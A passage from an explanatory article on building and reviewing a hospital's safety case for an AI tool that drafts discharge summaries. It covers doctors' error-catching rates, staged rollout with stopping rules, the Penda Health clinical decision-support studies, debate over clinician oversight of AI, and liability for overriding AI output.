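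| Evidence | A check of 300 drafts, 9 of which had a serious error; a test in which ten doctors properly corrected 24 of 40 inserted errors |
| Assumptions | Doctors check as carefully on the ward as in the test; the inserted errors resemble the tool's own; doctors don't miss more errors in the cases where the tool makes more; the supplier doesn't change the tool |
| Conclusion | The evidence does not support the claim. Doctors would miss about 120 serious errors a year |

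The doctors' low correction rate could be due to chance, but its 95% interval reaches 80% only if the intraclass correlation among results from the same doctor is about 0.5 or higher.

The hospital also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A safety case has to show that doctors correct at least 80% of the tool's errors, so the whole interval should lie above 80%, although a supplier might say that a tool passes unless the test rules out 80%. In a test with 40 results, doctors would have to correct at least 37 errors if the results are independent, or 39 if the correlation is 0.2. Correcting 32 would match the threshold, but the true rate could then be as low as 65%, which would mean 104 missed errors a year.

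A manager who wants the tool may now argue that the limit should be higher, because few of the 120 wrong summaries in 10,000 will harm a patient and the drafts save doctors hours of typing. This could be a reasonable argument, but the manager should have made it before the test. If the hospital does change the limit, it should record the old limit, the test result and the reason for the change in the safety case.

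### Refuse, restrict, redesign or pilot

Refusing the tool is the right choice if the supplier can't fix it. But some doctors may respond by pasting patients' notes into an ordinary chatbot. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, point out that the hospital has not validated such chatbots and does not log or monitor their use.

A restriction is useful only if it excludes the drafts that doctors and the tool handle worst. The hospital might exclude patients whose medicines changed during their stay. If the tool then made serious errors in 1.5% of the remaining drafts, doctors who corrected 60% of them would leave serious errors in 0.6% of those drafts, exactly the limit. The hospital would have no margin if the ward proved harder than the test.

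Redesigning the tool looks more promising. If the software copied the medicines from the medication chart, about 90 of the 300 serious errors would remain, mostly omitted follow-up requests and false diagnoses. Doctors missed three in ten of each kind in the test, so they would miss about 27 of the 90. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that miss rate, 52%, they would miss about 47. The new version might pass, but the hospital has to test it with doctors first, because a reliable medicines list could make them less careful with the rest of the draft.

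A limited pilot is also possible if another control replaces the doctors' check, which failed its test. A pharmacist could compare each signed summary with the record before the summary leaves the hospital. At five minutes each, checking a pilot of 500 summaries would take about 42 hours. The pharmacist would probably find about six serious errors that doctors had missed, or fewer if the pharmacist missed some too.

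The hospital decides to ask for the redesign and test it.

### Weaknesses a reviewer should look for

Someone who did not write the safety case should review it, and should try to build the strongest case against release.

| Weakness | How it might appear in this safety case |
|---|---|
| The same control counts twice | The supplier lowers its risk score because doctors will review drafts, and the hospital starts from that score and lowers it again for the same review |
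| An average hides a dangerous result | The hospital reports the 60% correction rate but leaves out the 20% for missing apixaban |
| The evidence comes from other conditions | Volunteers with plenty of time took the test, or they used an earlier version |
| An absence of reports counts as evidence | The case cites "no incidents", but nobody compared the summaries with the records |
| Only good results appear | The case describes the successful retest and omits the failed first test |
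| Nobody is responsible for an assumption | The case assumes five minutes per draft, but no manager has put that time into the rota |

The last weakness is easy to miss because the assumption may have been true during the test. The reviewer can ask who will notice when it stops being true and what that person will do.

### From simulation to general use

Even if the redesigned tool passes its test, the hospital should introduce it in stages. A simulation can't reproduce everything about a ward, and a fault affects fewer patients if the hospital finds it while only one ward uses the tool.

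| Stage | Who uses the drafts | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody; doctors write summaries as before | How often and how the tool errs with real patients |
| Supervised pilot | Doctors on one or two wards; a pharmacist checks every signed summary | How many of the tool's own errors doctors correct |
| Early wider use | Doctors on more wards; a pharmacist checks a random sample | Whether results hold once doctors are used to the tool |

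During silent running, the tool drafts summaries for real patients, and testers compare them with the records. If 30 of 1,000 sampled drafts had serious errors, testers would estimate the serious error rate at between 2.1% and 4.3%. They would also learn which kinds of error are common and whether the software slows down on a busy afternoon, but not whether doctors catch the errors.

In the supervised pilot, the hospital saves each unedited draft, the signed summary and the patient's record as it stood at the time. If a serious error appears only in the draft, the doctor corrected it. If it appears in both, the doctor missed it, and if it appears only in the signed summary, the doctor introduced it. The testers need the record for all three judgements, because comparing the draft with the signed summary shows only whether the text changed.

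Researchers who publish an early live evaluation of this sort can follow DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for AI systems that support clinical decisions. Its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones include describing the users and their training, how often users departed from the AI's recommendations, and any errors and malfunctions. The guideline sets no pass mark. A drafting tool is not strictly decision support, but the hospital could use the same items to plan its pilot report.

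The hospital should write its stopping rules before the pilot begins. Some events, such as serious harm to a patient from an error in a draft, should stop the pilot at once. Others are worrying only if they accumulate. If missed errors occurred at the limit of 0.6%, 500 summaries would contain three on average, and 2,000 would contain 12. The table gives the chance that each of two possible rules would stop the pilot.

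| Stopping rule | If 0.6% of summaries have a missed error | If 1.2% do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the 7th missed error in 500 summaries | 3% | 39% |
| Stop at the 19th missed error in 2,000 summaries | 4% | 87% |

The smaller pilot would usually fail to stop a tool that was twice as dangerous as the hospital allows. A hospital that can test only 500 summaries could choose a stricter rule and accept more false alarms. This is sensible when stopping the tool means that doctors go back to writing their own summaries for a while.

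### What live use revealed at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, found several faults in its AI tool only after clinicians began using it with patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The paper lists 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579 visits.

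In this case the AI checked the clinician, the reverse of the discharge-summary example. The tool, AI Consult, read what clinicians entered during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore its advice.

Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study therefore supports using AI as a second check on clinicians, but it doesn't show how well clinicians catch an AI's mistakes.

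Penda had prepared carefully. Its staff reviewed 100 random cases from an earlier version, comparing the record before and after the AI's advice, and found no unsafe advice. They then tested the new version extensively before giving it to half of the clinicians. Even so, the first month of live use exposed new problems:

- Responses became slow when many clinicians used the tool at once, so advice arrived too late. Staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work.
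- Red alerts were not reliably visible. An infant with low oxygen died after the AI had issued several red alerts, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.
- Some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when it was awkward or too late to change the treatment.

A simulation with ten users would not have overloaded the system, and participants who followed instructions would not have written their notes late. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. After Penda fixed the software and coached the clinicians, the share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for those without it. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors during the first month were small enough to be due to chance.

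The AI ran silently for clinicians without the tool. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain, died after the AI had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. A hospital that runs a tool silently should decide in advance whether anyone will look at the output in time to help a patient, and what that person should do. In the discharge-summary example, a tester might notice that the hidden draft lists apixaban, which the doctor's own summary omits.

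The tool used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Those physicians worked from written records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

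*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients in the same network. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Notes were better with the tool. Experts judged 42 of 1,000 outputs with red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, whereas Penda's early audit had found no unsafe advice. The version, the reviewers and the choice of cases all differed, so this doesn't prove that the tool got worse, but the early audit was a poor guide to how safe the later version's advice would be.

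Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. A single hospital therefore can't use patient outcomes to judge whether the doctors' check works, and has to count errors in the summaries instead.

### When the tool changes or fails

Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as specific to one version of the model. A safety case is also specific to one version, though a change may affect only part of it. If the model changes, the evidence about the tool's errors is out of date, and the evidence about whether doctors catch them probably is too, because the new errors may be harder to spot. A new screen layout mainly affects the evidence about doctors. If physiotherapists start using the tool, the safety case does not cover their use of it. The hospital's contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance, so that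 the hospital can repeat the relevant tests before the change or keep the old version until it has repeated them.

Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals review failures after release the way surgeons review deaths and complications at morbidity and mortality meetings, without assigning blame. The hospital would save the input, the AI's output, the tool's version, the user's role and any logs. Reviewers would then work out what exposed the weakness, how it produced a risk and how it affected care. They would assign a named person a corrective action, such as redesigning the workflow or restricting the tool's use, and record any missing log as a separate weakness.

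The proposal is untested in practice. Two reviewers, apparently co-authors of the paper, classified five illustrative cases and agreed on every category. The proposal would help most with errors that somebody notices, so the hospital would still need to sample signed summaries to find the unnoticed ones.

### Whether the clinician's check should count as a control

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The EU's AI Act requires that qualified people be able to interpret and override a high-risk system's output, but the EU's medical device regulation does not specifically require human oversight (*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*).

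Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to catch errors moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention. They consider it a fragile assumption that a clinician can care for patients and also reliably catch a complex system's errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call such oversight "symbolic reassurance" and add that a lone reviewer may miss harms that fall on particular groups of patients. They would give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and shift liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

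The legal scholar Nicholson Price similarly argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that clinicians are poorly prepared to oversee AI, and that performance standards should allow for differences between the people who use a tool. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) presents his article as a call to reduce clinicians' role in this oversight.

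Clinician review of AI output also has defenders. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, describes an effective human in the loop as the best way to protect patients, limit liability and preserve clinical reasoning. The American Medical Association insists that physicians remain central to care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

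Some of this disagreement is about whether clinicians have what they need to oversee the tool. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, whose commentary Duke Health summarises, want institutions to provide the conditions for effective oversight (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) from a tool's purchase to its retirement. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* similarly recommends specifying who reviews an output, when, with what information and with what power to reverse a decision.

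The conditions are useful for finding out why a check fails, but meeting them doesn't prove that the check works. The doctors in the hospital's test could open the whole record and change anything in the draft, and 16 of the 40 errors still got through. The hospital can credit the check with catching 60% of errors, the rate measured in the test.

A more radical objection, made by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla in a *JAMA* essay, is that human review can make results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their argument. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a human reduced performance when the AI alone was better than the human alone, and improved it when the human was better. They say results get worse because people tend to override good advice and lose skills they don't use.

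*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) relies mostly on evidence from simulations, as its authors acknowledge, and two of them have financial interests in AI companies. It also notes that many participants in studies where AI outperformed people using AI had never used an advanced system before. These studies mostly concern tasks such as diagnosis, so they don't directly show what happens when a doctor compares a draft with a medication chart.

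The same effect could occur with drafts, though, and the hospital can estimate when. Review removes serious errors from wrong drafts and adds some to correct ones. With *e* again the tool's serious error rate, *m* the doctors' miss rate and *s* the share of correct drafts in which they introduce a serious error, review does more good than harm when

*e* > *s* ÷ (1 − *m* + *s*).

In the test, *m* was 40% and *s* was 1 in 160, which puts the break-even point at an error rate of about 1%. At the present error rate of 3%, doctors would remove 180 serious errors a year and add about 61. If a better model cut the rate to 0.5% and doctors behaved the same way, they would remove 30 and add about 62. Review that makes the present tool safer could therefore make a more accurate one less safe. The true break-even point could be very different, however, because the figure for *s* rests on a single spoiled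 draft.

### Liability for overriding the AI

Doctors may hesitate to reject an AI's output if they expect a court to hold the rejection against them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experiments in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case.

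Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives comparison figures from the same study for the brain bleed. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was used, and half did when the AI also missed the bleed. The radiologist therefore looked worse when the AI disagreed, and may have been protected a little when the AI made the same mistake. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they knew the AI's error rate.

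In these scenarios the radiologist was wrong, and the AI was right whenever it disagreed. The experiments don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who rejected a false alarm, or one who signed a draft with the wrong dose. Experts told Bettelheim that few legal precedents exist. But doctors can't know in advance when the AI will turn out to be right, so the findings give them a reason to go along with it when in doubt. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans.

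How doctors check the AI's work may also affect their legal risk. In a related experiment described by Penn State, mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Bettelheim reports that double-checking could reduce doctors' legal risk, if they can find the time. A log showing that a doctor opened the medication chart before signing might help that doctor in a dispute, while a log showing a ten-second review could hurt. Doctors should know before the tool goes live that the hospital keeps such logs.

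These experiments concern American juries, whereas in England judges decide clinical negligence claims, and patients usually claim against the NHS trust that employs a hospital doctor. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in November 2026 that calls for laws to protect physicians who use AI tools as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the policy would also make hospitals responsible when an AI product they require staff to use causes harmful errors. Under such a rule, a hospital could not defend itself by pointing to the doctor's signature, and would have a stronger financial reason to find out before release how many of the tool's errors its doctors miss.
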